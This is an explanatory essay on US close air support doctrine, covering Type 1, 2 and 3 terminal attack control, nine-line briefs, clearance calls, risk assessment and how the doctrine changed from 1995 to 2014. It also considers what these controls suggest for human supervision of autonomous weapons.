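# Type 1, 2 and 3 Control in Close Air Support, and What They Offer for Supervising Autonomous Weapons

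## Close air support and the controller who clears the attack

Close air support is air attack on enemy targets near friendly ground forces. It endangers those forces more than most other bombing does, because a weapon that falls short, or that flies accurately to a wrong coordinate, can kill the troops who asked for it. For that reason, the United States and its NATO allies normally require a specially trained controller, usually on the ground, to clear the aircrew to attack before they release weapons. American doctrine sorts this clearance into three types of control. In Types 1 and 2 the controller clears each attack separately, and in Type 3 one clearance covers several attacks within stated limits.

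The scheme appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), a manual for all the U.S. armed services. The manual defines close air support as an air attack on a hostile target that is close to friendly forces, where the mission must be integrated in detail with what those forces are shooting at and where they are going. The aircraft may be aeroplanes or helicopters, flown by a crew on board or remotely.

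The Joint Chiefs set no distance for "close". They call the word situational and say it depends on the need for integration with ground forces. If an enemy position is three kilometres ahead of a tank column that is standing still, and nobody else is firing, a pilot could probably attack it with little reference to the troops. If the column will reach the position in six minutes while friendly artillery shells it, the aircraft have to fit into a gap in the shelling and finish before the tanks arrive, so the attack counts as close even though the distance is the same. Planners keep aircraft and shells apart by distance, altitude or timing, and each method needs someone who knows both the ground plan and the aircraft's path.

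These procedures developed slowly. The Joint Chiefs open their first chapter with a 1990 passage in which Professor I. B. Holley wrote that armed forces had often corrected their joint procedures only after many failures in battle, and that close air support was the most pronounced case.

Commanders must follow the manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise, and NATO countries and other partners have used it as a basis for their own practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* of March 2025 still lists it, as publication 3-09.3, though only holders of a military access card can open the current text on the Joint Chiefs' site. The Air Force has cut the details of close air support tactics from its own doctrine on attacking land forces because the joint manual already describes them in full, according to its *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP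 3-03, Counterland Operations*.

### Who decides, who clears and who releases

The supported commander, the ground commander for whom the aircraft attack, makes the decision to use weapons. The Joint Chiefs give ground commanders final authority over all supporting fires in their areas, including artillery and aircraft, and assign responsibility for close air support to the lowest-level commander unless a higher commander keeps it. The supported commander decides the priority of targets, the effect the attack should have and its timing. An aircrew cannot take over as on-scene commander, however well it sees the battle, but the crew with the best view may lead the other aircraft in a coordinated attack.

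The commander delegates to the controller what the Joint Chiefs call terminal attack control, the authority to direct the manoeuvre of attacking aircraft and clear them to release weapons. The controller is usually a joint terminal attack controller, or JTAC, a post that the Joint Chiefs defined when they revised *Joint Publication 3-09.3* in 2003. Older texts use the term forward air controller, which survives for a controller who works from an aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020), the ground commander holds release authority within the area of operations and delegates it to trained controllers, who in turn clear the aircraft. The commander does not usually delegate it to the aircrew, with the possible exception of an airborne controller. The Air Force replaced this edition in October 2024 and, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), will soon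 revise the publication again.

A soldier who points a laser at an enemy vehicle, or reads its coordinates over the radio, performs what the Joint Chiefs call terminal guidance, which carries no authority to clear an attack. A joint fires observer, a soldier who feeds targeting data to the controller, cannot clear an attack either. The observer may, however, call an abort at any time to prevent friendly fire or keep an aircraft safe, so more people can stop an attack than can clear one.

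The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) distinguishes three levels of fitness for the job. A certified controller has graduated from a formal school and completed initial training. A qualified controller has also completed training for the unit's mission and passed an evaluation. Qualified controllers stay current only if there are no gaps in their continuation training. The other U.S. services and the partner nations in a common agreement recognise these controllers, so a pilot can accept clearance from a controller they have never met, from another service or country.

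The aircrew fly the aircraft, aim and release the weapon. They recommend which weapon to use and choose their tactics within any constraints the controller sets, while the controller concentrates on the effect on the target. Even after clearance, the crew must keep looking, because the Joint Chiefs require every participant to make every effort to identify friendly units, enemy forces and civilians before targeting, clearing fires and releasing weapons.

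If a ground commander needs aircraft when no qualified controller is available, or when the controller can no longer help, the Joint Chiefs still allow the attack. The aircrew then take on more of the detailed integration that the controller would have done. Army attack helicopters follow a different routine, which the Army calls close combat attack and does not regard as close air support. A controller should therefore not expect their crews to know the procedures below without extra coordination and training.

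### One request, from the first call to the release

Suppose an infantry company comes under machine-gun fire from a tree line and cannot move. The company commander decides to use aircraft to silence the gun, and the controller with the company requests them. The request is classed as immediate because it comes too late for the regular tasking cycle. In the Air Force system, it goes to an air support operations center, which can send aircraft already on call or divert a scheduled mission. On-call aircraft wait on the ground or circle near units that expect a fight. The Joint Chiefs advise controllers to ask as soon as they have a rough location and know what effect the commander wants, since the aircraft need time to arrive.

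On arrival, the crew check in and tell the controller what weapons they carry and how long they can stay. The controller describes the situation, including any threat to the aircraft and the position of friendly troops, and then states a game plan. The plan must include at least the type of control and the method of attack. The method of attack determines whether the crew must find the target themselves or may release on given coordinates.

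The controller then sends the nine-line brief, a message in a fixed format that gives the crew what they need for the attack. For the company under fire, it might read as follows.

| Line | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Point from which the attack run starts | Directly overhead |
| 2 | Heading from that point to the target | Not needed from overhead |
| 3 | Distance from that point to the target | Not needed from overhead |
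| 4 | Target elevation | 450 feet |
| 5 | Target description | Machine gun in a tree line |
| 6 | Target location | A map grid reference |
| 7 | Mark on the target, or terminal guidance | Smoke from a mortar round |
| 8 | Position of friendly troops | 600 metres south |
| 9 | Route out after the attack | North, then back overhead |

Controllers pass the lines in this order without saying the line numbers, so a pilot copying them down identifies each one by its position. Any restrictions follow the ninth line. Here the controller might tell the crew to attack from east to west, along the company's front, so that a bomb falling long or short still lands clear of the troops.

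The crew then read back the target elevation, the target location and the restrictions. Readback catches transmission errors, such as a pilot hearing "five" for "nine", but it does not catch a controller's misreading of the map, because the crew will accurately repeat the wrong grid reference.

Correlation can catch that second kind of mistake. In this exchange, the controller confirms that the crew, or a third party such as another aircraft with a laser, has acquired the correct target or mark. In the example, the crew might report smoke beside a bend in the road, and the controller might answer that the gun is fifty metres north of the smoke. If the crew see no road, both sides know something is wrong. The exchange may begin before the nine-line brief, and the Joint Chiefs require it on every close air support attack, whatever the type of control. It works better when the pilot and controller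 can both see the tree line and compare what they see, because a pilot who has only the controller's coordinates has little with which to challenge them.

Once the target is agreed, the aircraft turn in. Under Type 1 or Type 2 control, the controller says "cleared hot", which permits release on that run only. Under Type 3, the controller says "cleared to engage", which also permits further attacks in the same engagement. The pilot aims and releases. The crew and controller then report the damage, and those on the ground judge whether the gun needs a second attack.

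### Interdiction, where the aircrew need no controller

On another day, the same pilot could attack an enemy supply convoy with the same kind of bomb without speaking to a controller. That mission is air interdiction, which destroys or delays enemy forces before they can act against friendly troops, far enough away that nobody has to coordinate each mission with those troops' fire and movement. According to the U.S. Air Force, interdiction crews use their weapons under the rules of engagement and the theatre's standards for identifying targets, and need no additional clearance. Commanders can delegate release authority to the crew because the risk of friendly fire is lower. Beyond a boundary on the map called the fire support coordination line, the air component commander, or the air control system under that commander, delegates this authority. Special operations troops or surveillance aircraft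 may still help crews find targets.

A mission can change from interdiction to close air support in flight. The Air Force gives the example of a special operations team that finds targets for interdiction aircraft. If the enemy discovers the team, the aircraft may have to defend it, and a mission that began with ground troops supporting aircraft becomes close air support.

The Joint Chiefs also permit close air support procedures on missions that need a controller's clearance but no detailed integration with ground forces, and they describe the types of control as tools against collateral damage as well as friendly fire. Clearance can therefore let a commander control which targets are attacked even when no friendly troops are nearby. Brady (2020), in an article for the air power site Balloons to Drones, wants ground commanders, controllers and aircrews to apply the procedures flexibly, based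 on an assessment of the risk, so that attacks can keep a more effective tempo. Still, the system was designed first to protect friendly troops, and anyone who wants to apply it to other weapons should keep that in mind.

### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A munition that circles over an area, looks for armoured vehicles and dives on one that its software recognises is autonomous, whereas a guided bomb that flies to coordinates entered by its crew is not, because people chose the target. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep enough knowledge of, and influence over, a weapon's attacks to be accountable for them. Campaigners, lawyers and governments disagree about how much is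 enough, and some of them doubt that the phrase is useful.

Someone supervising an autonomous weapon faces questions that controllers already handle routinely: whether the supervisor must see the target, whether one approval covers one attack or several and within what limits, and who may call a halt. The three types of control give graded answers to the first two questions, and armed forces have used them in combat. Type 3 attracts the most interest because the controller approves a set of attacks in advance instead of clearing each one, which looks much like switching on a weapon and letting it operate within set limits.

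But the resemblance is limited, because the controller gives "cleared to engage" to a trained crew who have taken part in correlation, know the commander's intent and must themselves try to tell friend, enemy and civilian apart before they release weapons. The controller can step back partly because the crew is still doing this work. With an autonomous weapon, either the software does it or the supervisor has to do it before activation.

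## Types 1, 2 and 3 step by step

The type of control determines how far a controller may step back from an attack. The controller announces it in the game plan, before reading out the nine-line brief, so that the crew know how the controller intends to keep the risk down and whether each attack needs its own clearance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the types by those two things. Under Type 1, the controller watches the attacking aircraft, judges its line of approach and controls every attack individually. Under Type 2, the controller relies on other safeguards but still controls every attack individually. Under Type 3, the controller relies on other safeguards and judges them good enough to allow several attacks in one engagement.

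According to the Joint Chiefs, the type of control imposes no requirement on the aircrew. Crews make different radio calls under different types, but what they must see of the target depends on the method of attack, so Type 1 does not require them to see more than Type 3 does.

These definitions and the steps below come from the November 2014 edition of the manual. The Joint Chiefs revised it in 2019, and the current text, which is restricted, may differ in places.

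### The briefing and the clearance calls

All three types begin with the game plan, the nine-line brief, readback and correlation. Before the brief, the controller finds the target or, under Types 2 and 3, may get its position from someone else who can see it. After the brief, the crew check that the position they copied down is where they would expect the target to be. *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Close Air Support (CAS)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2003), an earlier edition of the same manual, gives several ways to check, including plotting the point on a map and looking at it with the aircraft's infrared sensor or radar.

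After that, under Types 1 and 2 the controller gives clearance while the aircraft is running in at the target, but under Type 3 the controller gives it before the first run begins. The controller has a small set of fixed phrases for giving clearance.

| Call | Type of control | Meaning for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue" | All | Carry on with the approach, but do not release yet |
| "Continue dry" | All, with the words "Type 3" in front under Type 3 | Fly the pass without releasing anything |
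| "Cleared hot" | 1 and 2 | You may release on this pass |
| "Cleared to engage" | 3 | You may attack within the limits I have set |
| "Abort" | All | Stop the attack |

Controllers may say "cleared" only when they want weapons to leave the aircraft. If a controller said "cleared to proceed" over a bad radio, the pilot might catch only the first word and take it as permission to release weapons. Controllers say "continue" to answer a crew without giving that permission. They say "continue dry" in training or for a show of force, in which an aircraft makes a threatening pass without dropping anything.

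### Type 1

A controller uses Type 1 when they need to control each attack individually and see both the aircraft and the target every time. The Joint Chiefs recommend it when watching the aircraft and analysing its approach is the best available way to hit the target without endangering friendly troops or anything else nearby.

The controller judges attack geometry, the Joint Chiefs' term for the aircraft's position and path relative to the target and to friendly troops. An unguided bomb keeps the aircraft's motion after release, so a trained observer who can see where the nose points can predict roughly where the bomb will land. If friendly troops hold one ridge and the enemy holds the next, a pilot who confuses the two may read back the grid reference perfectly and still point the aircraft at the wrong ridge. Readback will not expose that mistake, but a controller watching the aircraft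 can see it and refuse clearance.

A controller cannot judge from the aircraft's geometry where a bomb guided by satellite or inertial navigation will land, because the bomb steers to the coordinates in its memory whatever the aircraft was doing at release. If one digit is wrong, the approach can look faultless and the bomb will still miss, so the Joint Chiefs write that controllers should not use Type 1 for these weapons. A controller using Type 1 may also rule out other weapons that can turn sharply away from the direction of the aircraft's nose.

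Once correlation is complete, the attack goes as follows.

1. If the controller has asked for it, the crew report "IP inbound" as they leave the initial point, where the run starts.
2. The crew call "in" as they enter the last phase of the attack, before release. The controller may have told them to add the direction they are coming from.
3. The controller finds the aircraft by eye.
4. The controller judges its geometry against the target, the friendly troops and anything else that a stray bomb could hit.
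5. The controller answers "cleared hot", "continue dry" or "abort".

The controller waits to say "cleared hot" until the aircraft has finished manoeuvring onto the target. Before then its nose is still turning, so the controller would be judging a path that the bomb will not follow.

This leaves little time. The Joint Chiefs noted in 2003 that a crew attacking in level flight from medium altitude may release more than four miles from the target. At 450 knots, for example, a nine-mile run lasts 72 seconds and the aircraft reaches the four-mile point after 40. By then the crew must have settled on their line of attack, and the controller must have found a small aircraft several miles away, judged its approach and radioed a decision. If the controller cannot find the aircraft, the crew may have to change their approach to make it easier to see, perhaps by flying lower or closer than they would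 like.

The controller speaks last before release, and a crew who hear nothing have no clearance.

### Type 2

A controller uses Type 2 when each attack still needs individual control but the controller cannot see the aircraft at the moment of release or cannot see the target. The Joint Chiefs' examples include night, bad weather, weapons released from high altitude or long range, and attacks in support of troops already under fire.

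A controller who cannot see the target must still know where it is, using accurate, real-time targeting data from another source, such as a scout, a joint fires observer, a special operations team, a drone or even a crew flying close air support. If the source is an aircrew, the controller's check is weaker than it looks, because the crew that supplies the target's position may also attack it. When the controller depends on a single remote source, the Joint Chiefs want the data to go through the commander's battle staff, who check that the target is valid.

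Type 2 follows the same steps as Type 1, except that the controller is not required to see the aircraft or judge its geometry. The controller should still make every effort to do both, because a controller who can see the aircraft is better placed to call off a bad attack. When that is impossible, the controller can use the crew's "in" call as a check. If the controller has restricted the heading, the call must include the crew's direction, as in "in from the south", so that the controller can compare it with the restriction. This is a weaker check than watching the aircraft's nose, since a lost pilot may in good faith report the intended direction instead of the actual one. The crew must also call early enough for the controller to answer before the release point.

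The 2003 edition includes a sample attack on a dug-in T-80 tank, with friendly troops in contact with the enemy 1,000 metres to its south. The controller passes the brief and restricts the attack to headings between 300 and 345 degrees. The crew read back the elevation, grid reference and headings, and the controller confirms the readback. The crew then plot the target on a map. When they report "IP inbound", the controller says only "continue". As a courtesy, they give a one-minute warning, which helps the controller follow an attack from long range, and then call "in south". The controller replies "cleared hot", which is the crew's first permission to release.

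A controller can clear several aircraft attacking together with one call by adding "flight" after their call sign, as in "Ragin' 41, flight, cleared hot". The Joint Chiefs allow the controller either to do this or to clear each aircraft in turn, depending on the situation. Their definition of the call also covers Type 1, but a Type 1 controller would have to see every aircraft and judge its approach before giving the clearance.

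The controller must clear a repeat attack separately. In the 2003 edition, the Joint Chiefs required this clearance before release, as on the first run, and required the controller to pass any correction while the aircraft was coming round. The correction might be as short as "from lead's hits, north 100", meaning that the next pilot should aim 100 metres north of where the leader's bombs fell. The controller can therefore use the result of one attack to decide about the next. In Type 2, the controller again gives the final clearance before release.

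### Type 3

A controller uses Type 3 to clear several attacks within a single engagement, subject to specific restrictions. As under Type 2, the controller must see the target or use another source with accurate real-time data, and should try to see the aircraft.

The controller states the restrictions in the remarks that follow the nine-line brief. The Joint Chiefs give four examples: a period of time, a geographic boundary, one or more attack headings, and a specific set of targets. The crew must read the restrictions back. The supported unit's battle staff must approve the targeting data in every Type 3 attack, whereas under Type 2 the Joint Chiefs ask for that approval when the data comes from a single remote source.

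From that point the attack proceeds in this order.

1. The controller makes sure, through correlation, that the crew have the correct target or targets.
2. The controller says "cleared to engage", or "Type 3, continue dry" if the crew are not to release weapons.
3. Before the first release, the crew report "commencing engagement".
4. The crew attack as often as they judge necessary within the limits. The controller follows the engagement by eye, by radio and through any data link.
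5. The crew report "engagement complete".

Between "commencing engagement" and "engagement complete", the crew need not say anything unless the controller has told them to. They choose when to make each attack and, where the target set contains several vehicles, which one to hit next. The controller can call an abort throughout, but nobody on the ground has to speak before the crew release the second, third or fourth weapon. The crew also make the last required call before the first release.

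The limits also differ in how hard they are to apply. A pilot needs only a clock to keep to a ten-minute window, and a wide river is easy to recognise from the air. A target set is harder, because the pilot must look at each vehicle and decide whether it belongs to the set.

### Changing the type before an attack begins

The staff who approve an attack also approve its type of control, so a controller who wants to change the type should coordinate with them. The Joint Chiefs also require the controller to make the change before the crew call "in" under Types 1 and 2, or before they report "commencing engagement" under Type 3. If the need arises later, the controller should abort the attack and brief the crew again.

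The deadline applies whether the controller wants more control or less. Suppose two aircraft have attacked under Type 3 when smoke begins to drift across the target, and the controller would now prefer to clear each run. Announcing "Type 2" over the radio would be dangerous, because one pilot might wait for "cleared hot" while another, halfway down a dive, still relied on the earlier clearance. Stopping both aircraft and starting again takes a few minutes but removes the doubt. A controller who only wants more information can ask the crews for extra reports without leaving Type 3.

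A controller can use different types of control at the same time. In one example from the Joint Chiefs, helicopters attack under Type 2 from a position the controller cannot see, while aeroplanes at low or medium altitude attack under Type 1 or Type 3. The type applies to a particular flight and its mission, so two crews talking to the same controller over the same battlefield may need different spoken clearances before they can release weapons.

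### A mechanized company north of a river

In the 2003 edition's worked example of Type 3, a reconnaissance team has spotted a company of mechanized infantry, soldiers who ride in armoured vehicles, approaching from 15 kilometres to the north. A river separates the enemy from friendly forces, and the commander and staff are confident they know where their own troops are. Pilots in a formation of Harrier jets circling nearby have confirmed the sighting with their sensors. The commander authorises Type 3 control.

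The controller briefs the crew on a run of nine nautical miles, heading north, against a mechanized company in the open. The nearest friendly troops are 3,000 metres southeast of the target. The crew read back the elevation and grid reference. The controller then clears them to engage from minute 45 to minute 55 of the hour and tells them to attack north of the river. The controller also hands them over to the reconnaissance team, which can mark the target with a laser from 3,000 metres to the south. The crew read back the times.

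The team and the crew now agree on the target. The team say the vehicles are on the north bank, 100 metres west of a bridge, and ask the crew to report when they see the bridge. The crew report a brown suspension bridge and, just west of it, a large staging area with vehicles parked in rows. The team confirm that this is the target, give an attack heading between 300 and 320 degrees, and say the laser will be on the southernmost vehicle. The Harriers make several attacks and report at minute 55 that they have finished. The controller follows by radio throughout.

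In the 2003 dialogue, the crew have clearance before they identify the vehicles, and they do not read back the order to stay north of the river. Under the 2014 procedure, the controller would make sure that the crew had identified the right vehicles and had read back both the river limit and the times before saying "cleared to engage". The crew would also have to announce "commencing engagement".

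If the commander wanted Type 2 for the same target, the controller could stay in the same place and rely on the same reconnaissance team, but would clear each attack separately at the end of the run. The first Harrier calls "in from the southeast", which fits the permitted headings. If the team's latest report is that the vehicles are still beside the bridge, the controller says "cleared hot", and then does the same for the second aircraft. If the team reports after the second attack that civilians have walked into the staging area, the controller withholds the third clearance. Under Type 3, somebody would have to notice the civilians and interrupt an engagement already under way. Ten minutes may still be a sensible period for the mission, but under Type 2 each release within it needs its own clearance.

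Type 1 would take more rearranging. A controller with the main force, up to 15 kilometres from the vehicles, could not see them or tell where a Harrier was pointing. A qualified controller would have to be with the reconnaissance team, or fly near the target as an airborne controller. On each run, a controller near the river would check that the vehicles were still there, pick out the Harrier, wait for it to steady on its heading and judge whether a bomb released on that line would land among the vehicles before saying "cleared hot". The team would accept a longer stay within sight of the enemy, and more visual work for one person, in exchange for an independent check of every approach.

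Type 3 is useful here mainly because it frees the controller's attention and lets the pilots decide when to attack. Saving time matters less because, at the illustrative speed used above, four aircraft flying the nine-mile run one after another would need under five minutes, which fits easily into the window even with a separate clearance for each. The time saved would matter more with twenty runs, or with other flights calling on the same radio frequency.

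### Four runs and the decisions behind them

Suppose four Harriers each make one run, at minutes 46, 48, 51 and 54. A decision here is any point at which one person could prevent a weapon's release by withholding approval or action. The supported commander's decision to attack counts once under every type. Each pilot's decision to release also counts under every type, because clearance permits a release but does not make it automatic.

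Under Type 1 the controller clears each of the four runs, which brings the total to nine decisions: one by the commander, four by the controller and four by the pilots. The total is the same under Type 2, where the controller has less information but as many chances to refuse. Under Type 3 the controller makes one decision, and the total falls to six. With twenty runs, the controller would make twenty decisions under Type 1 or Type 2 and still one under Type 3.

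If the four Harriers attacked together under Type 2, the controller could clear the whole flight with one "cleared hot", and the total would again be six. That clearance would still differ from a Type 3 clearance, because it would be seconds old when the weapons fell and would expire when the pass ended. A Type 3 "cleared to engage" given at minute 44 would be two minutes old at the first attack and ten minutes old at the last. For a laser-guided bomb to find a vehicle, one of the reconnaissance team must hold the laser on it. In the river example, a second person near the target therefore takes part in each attack, even under Type 3, while the controller only listens.

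The person who makes the last decision is not necessarily responsible for the result. According to the Joint Chiefs, the ground commander remains responsible for the attack if the crew have passed on all relevant information and have the correct target. Under Type 3, the pilots still make four of the six decisions. Without theirs, the same four attacks would rest on only the two decisions made by the commander and the controller.

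| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the controller uses it | Each attack needs individual control, and the controller must see both aircraft and target | Each attack needs individual control, but the controller cannot see the aircraft at release, the target, or either | The controller wants to clear several attacks in one engagement, within stated limits |
| Knowledge of the target | The controller sees it | The controller sees it or has accurate real-time data from another source | Same as Type 2, with approval of the data by the battle staff |
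| Knowledge of the aircraft | The controller sees it and judges its geometry on every run | The controller tries to see it, but need not | The controller tries to see it, but need not |
| Words of clearance | "Cleared hot" | "Cleared hot" | "Cleared to engage" |
| Moment of clearance | After the "in" call, once the aircraft has finished manoeuvring | After the "in" call, before release | After correlation, before the first run |
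| Extent of clearance | One pass | One pass | Every attack within the limits |
| Last required call before release | Controller: "cleared hot" | Controller: "cleared hot" | Crew: "commencing engagement", before the first release only |
| Deadline for changing type | Before the "in" call | Before the "in" call | Before "commencing engagement" |
| Controller's clearances for four separate runs | 4 | 4 | 1 |
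| Pilots' release decisions for four runs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total, with the commander's decision to attack | 9 | 9 | 6 |

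## How commanders choose a type, and how the rule has changed

Commanders use a tactical risk assessment to choose the type of control. The supported commander and staff estimate how much an attack would endanger friendly troops and civilians, decide whether to accept that risk, and reassess it as the battle changes. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 manual, the commander should use the assessment to decide whether to call for aircraft, which are not always the best option, and which type of control to use. The staff make recommendations, and the commander gives the controller guidance. Under some conditions, the commander leaves the choice of control to the controller.

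### What the commander weighs

Much of the assessment concerns how far the commander can trust the available picture of the battlefield. That picture comes from battle tracking, the continual updating of maps and displays with the positions of friendly troops, civilians and the enemy. The commander can trust a platoon's position more if the platoon reported it one minute ago rather than twenty. The Joint Chiefs also list the absence of information as a factor, so a commander who has heard nothing about civilians in a village should not assume that none are there. The commander also considers the radio links, the training of the unit and its staff, and the enemy's ability to hit the troops or the aircraft.

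The commander checks the targeting data separately, asking who or what supplied them, whether the target is moving, whether anyone can mark it and how easily the crew will find it. The Joint Chiefs sort coordinates into six categories by their likely error. In the best category, there is a 90 percent chance that the target lies within 6 metres of the stated point. In the worst, that distance is more than 305 metres, about half the gap between the infantry company and the machine gun in the earlier example. Better coordinates take time to produce, and the Joint Chiefs do not want controllers to delay an attack for them if the existing ones will achieve the desired effect.

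To assess the risk to civilians, the planner or controller works through five questions. Is it reasonably certain that the target is legitimate? Are civilians or protected buildings within reach of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or form of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians would the attack probably injure or kill? Is that excessive for the military gain, and does a higher commander have to decide? According to the Joint Chiefs, the main cause of collateral damage is failure to identify the target, which the first question addresses.

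These factors help commanders choose a type by showing which mistake is most likely. For the company under fire from the tree line, Type 1 is attractive if the controller can see the gun and the sky and the pilot speaks little English. The controller can watch the aircraft without relying on the conversation. The Joint Chiefs give language barriers as a reason for Type 1, along with doubts about a particular aircraft or its crew. After dark, with satellite-guided bombs and good coordinates from a laser rangefinder, the same controller would use Type 2. The Joint Chiefs write that this combination may reduce the risk more than Type 1 would. Type 3 would offer little benefit against a single gun.

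### Risk-estimate distances and danger close

The commander also needs to know how close to the troops a given weapon can safely land. Planners use risk-estimate distances, the distances from the target at which a weapon has a stated probability of incapacitating a friendly soldier. In 2003 the Joint Chiefs described distances for probabilities of 10 percent and 0.1 percent. The 2014 manual discusses only the 0.1 percent distance and refers planners to a separate handbook for the figures.

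If thirty soldiers stood at the 10 percent distance, an attack would incapacitate three of them on average. At the 0.1 percent distance it would incapacitate 0.03, or about one soldier in every 33 attacks. These are estimates for particular conditions, and trees, buildings, the height of the target or the aircraft's manner of attack can raise or lower the real risk considerably. They also assume that the weapon goes roughly where the controller wants it. If a bomb is sent to the company's own position by mistake, the company's distance from the enemy gives it no protection.

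An attack inside the 0.1 percent distance is "danger close". The AC-130 is a large aircraft that circles its target and fires from the side. In 1995 the Joint Chiefs set that distance at 200 metres for its 105-millimetre gun and 125 metres for its smaller guns. If friendly troops were 150 metres from the enemy, only the 105-millimetre gun would be danger close.

An attack can go ahead at danger close, but the supported commander must accept responsibility for the risk to friendly troops and confirm this by passing his or her initials to the aircraft through the controller. The initials record who accepted the risk but do not reduce it. The Joint Chiefs also advise the aircraft to attack parallel to the line of friendly troops, as in the tree-line example. Danger close does not determine the type of control, so a commander can give initials for a Type 1 or a Type 2 attack.

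### The rules before the types had numbers

The December 1995 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual had two levels of authority to release weapons, positive control and reasonable assurance. Under positive control, the normal level, the controller or an observer in contact with the controller had to be in a position to see both the aircraft and the target, and the crew had to confirm by voice that they saw the target or its mark. Only then could the controller say "cleared hot".

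Positive control could be direct or indirect. Under direct control, the controller watched the attack. If darkness, height or distance hid the aircraft, the controller could still clear it after confirming by other means that the crew had the right target and could see the friendly positions. Under indirect control, an observer watched the attack and the controller gave clearance based on what the observer reported. The Joint Chiefs did not prefer indirect control, and the ground commander had to authorise it.

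Reasonable assurance covered attacks in which jamming or low flying kept the clearance from reaching the crew. The joint force commander could set guidelines in advance that let crews attack anyway, provided they had already received the initial targeting information and the ground commander, controller and crew were all confident that the attack would not harm friendly troops. In a daytime attack, for example, the guidelines might require the crew to have seen the target mark. The Joint Chiefs warned that attacking this way raised the risk of friendly fire and should not become routine.

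Direct control resembles Type 1, and indirect control resembles a Type 2 attack that relies on an observer. None of these earlier rules closely resembles Type 3. Reasonable assurance allowed a crew to finish an attack when the radio failed, whereas Type 3 allows a crew to make several attacks while the radio is working.

The U.S. Marine Corps used similar ideas in *Close Air Support* (1998), whose table of contents lists final attack control but no numbered types. Under that manual, the controller who said "cleared hot" was ultimately responsible for preventing friendly fire. The 2014 joint manual leaves responsibility for the attack with the ground commander.

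### Satellite-guided bombs and the origin of the types

The 1995 rules assumed that somebody on the ground could normally see the aircraft and that the crew could see the target or a mark. The 2001 war in Afghanistan made both assumptions less reliable. *Bombs on Target*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that 45 small special operations teams spread out across the country with air controllers. It quotes Longoria, an Air Force officer, who gave the satellite-guided bomb and a small satellite radio as two of the reasons for the unexpectedly quick success. A controller with such a radio could send coordinates to an aircraft too high to see, and the bomb would steer to them whether or not the crew saw the target.

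When the Joint Chiefs published the three types in September 2003, they gave new technology as the reason, citing satellite navigation in aircraft and weapons, laser rangefinders and digital systems. That passage does not mention Afghanistan, so the connection with the war is an inference, though the equipment and the timing fit.

The type numbers were in use before the September 2003 manual. They already appeared in orders in force when American aircraft struck Marines at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in March 2003. The manual's list of changes also weakly suggests that readers knew the types. In it, the Joint Chiefs said that they had defined the post of joint terminal attack controller and added the term "terminal attack control", but said only that they had discussed the types in detail. The list does not show who devised the numbers or which service used them first.

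### What the Joint Chiefs changed between 2003 and 2014

The 2003 rules seemed to rank the types by risk, and a commander reading them would naturally conclude that Type 1 was the safe choice. The Joint Chiefs wrote that each type had its own procedures "with associated risk". Type 1 applied by default if the controller didn't specify a type when the aircraft arrived. Commanders could authorise Type 3 when the assessment showed a low risk of friendly fire, and the controller then gave what the manual called a "blanket" clearance to attack any target that met the restrictions.

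By 2014 the Joint Chiefs no longer tied the types to specific levels of risk, and they told commanders in two places not to do so. They also dropped the word "blanket" and the low-risk condition for Type 3. In 2003 they had listed troops in contact with the enemy among the situations that called for Type 1, but in 2014 they gave it as an example for Type 2.

The newer advice makes more sense for satellite-guided weapons, because a controller cannot tell from the aircraft's approach where the bombs will land and would do better to spend the time checking the coordinates.

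A commander can now approve Type 3 without first finding that the risk is low, but the Joint Chiefs require the controller to know more about the target. The 2003 steps for Type 3 began with the controller's brief to the crew. They did not require the controller to see the target or have current data on it, though an observer might be available to help. In the 2014 text, seeing the target or having such data is the first step. The test for giving clearance also became stricter. In 2003 the controller had to be satisfied that the crew were aware of the target area, and in 2014 that they had the correct target.

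Some of these changes may date from a July 2009 edition, which came between those of 2003 and 2014. The table shows the main differences among the 1995, 2003 and 2014 texts, along with some smaller ones.

| | December 1995 | September 2003 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Positive control, direct or indirect; reasonable assurance | Types 1, 2 and 3 | Types 1, 2 and 3, with the method of attack stated separately |
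| If the controller names no type | Does not arise | Type 1 applies | The controller must name one in the game plan |
| One clearance for several attacks | No category for it | Type 3, if the risk of friendly fire is low | Type 3, with no set level of risk |
| Target information for Type 3 | Does not arise | An observer may supply it | The controller must see the target or have accurate real-time data |
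| What the crew must see under Type 1, or under positive control in 1995 | The target or its mark | The target or its mark | Depends on the method of attack |
| Meaning of "troops in contact" | Friendly troops within 1 kilometre of the enemy | Same | Friendly troops under effective fire |
| Readback | When the controller asks for it | Required for target elevation, target location and restrictions | Same |

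The 2014 description of "troops in contact" excludes some situations that the 2003 one covered, such as an enemy patrol 800 metres away that has not fired. It also includes some that the 2003 one did not, such as troops under accurate fire from 1,500 metres.

The 2019 edition is restricted, and public documents reveal only a little of it. It clearly keeps the three types, because in November 2023 the U.S. Air Force still required its controllers to practise all of them, and separately to practise both methods of attack. Some teaching also still treats the types as a ladder. A U.S. Marine Corps training handout describes the game plan in the newer way, with a type of control and a method of attack, but then repeats the 2003 sentence about each type having an associated risk, so a student could easily learn from it the idea of a ladder that the Joint Chiefs had tried to remove.

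### The complaint that controllers clear too much

Brady, an A-10 pilot who wrote as a student at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, argues that American forces now clear individual attacks when they don't need to. In an example based on a real mission against Islamic State, a crew found a column of vehicles 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. Controllers hundreds of kilometres away approved the strike by satellite radio but still imposed Type 2 control, telling the crew to drop single satellite-guided bombs 30 seconds apart and expect clearance on the final approach.

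Brady starts from the purpose of the procedures, which is to prevent friendly fire and fit air attacks into the ground commander's plan. If friendly fire is practically impossible, most of the reason for close control disappears, but close control still causes delay. Brady adds that the system wastes aircrews' abilities. Artillery crews usually fire at positions that somebody else gives them, while pilots can find and aim at targets themselves. Under the usual procedures, pilots wait for a controller to nominate the target, even one they discovered. Brady expects this waiting to be a serious disadvantage against an enemy as capable as the United States.

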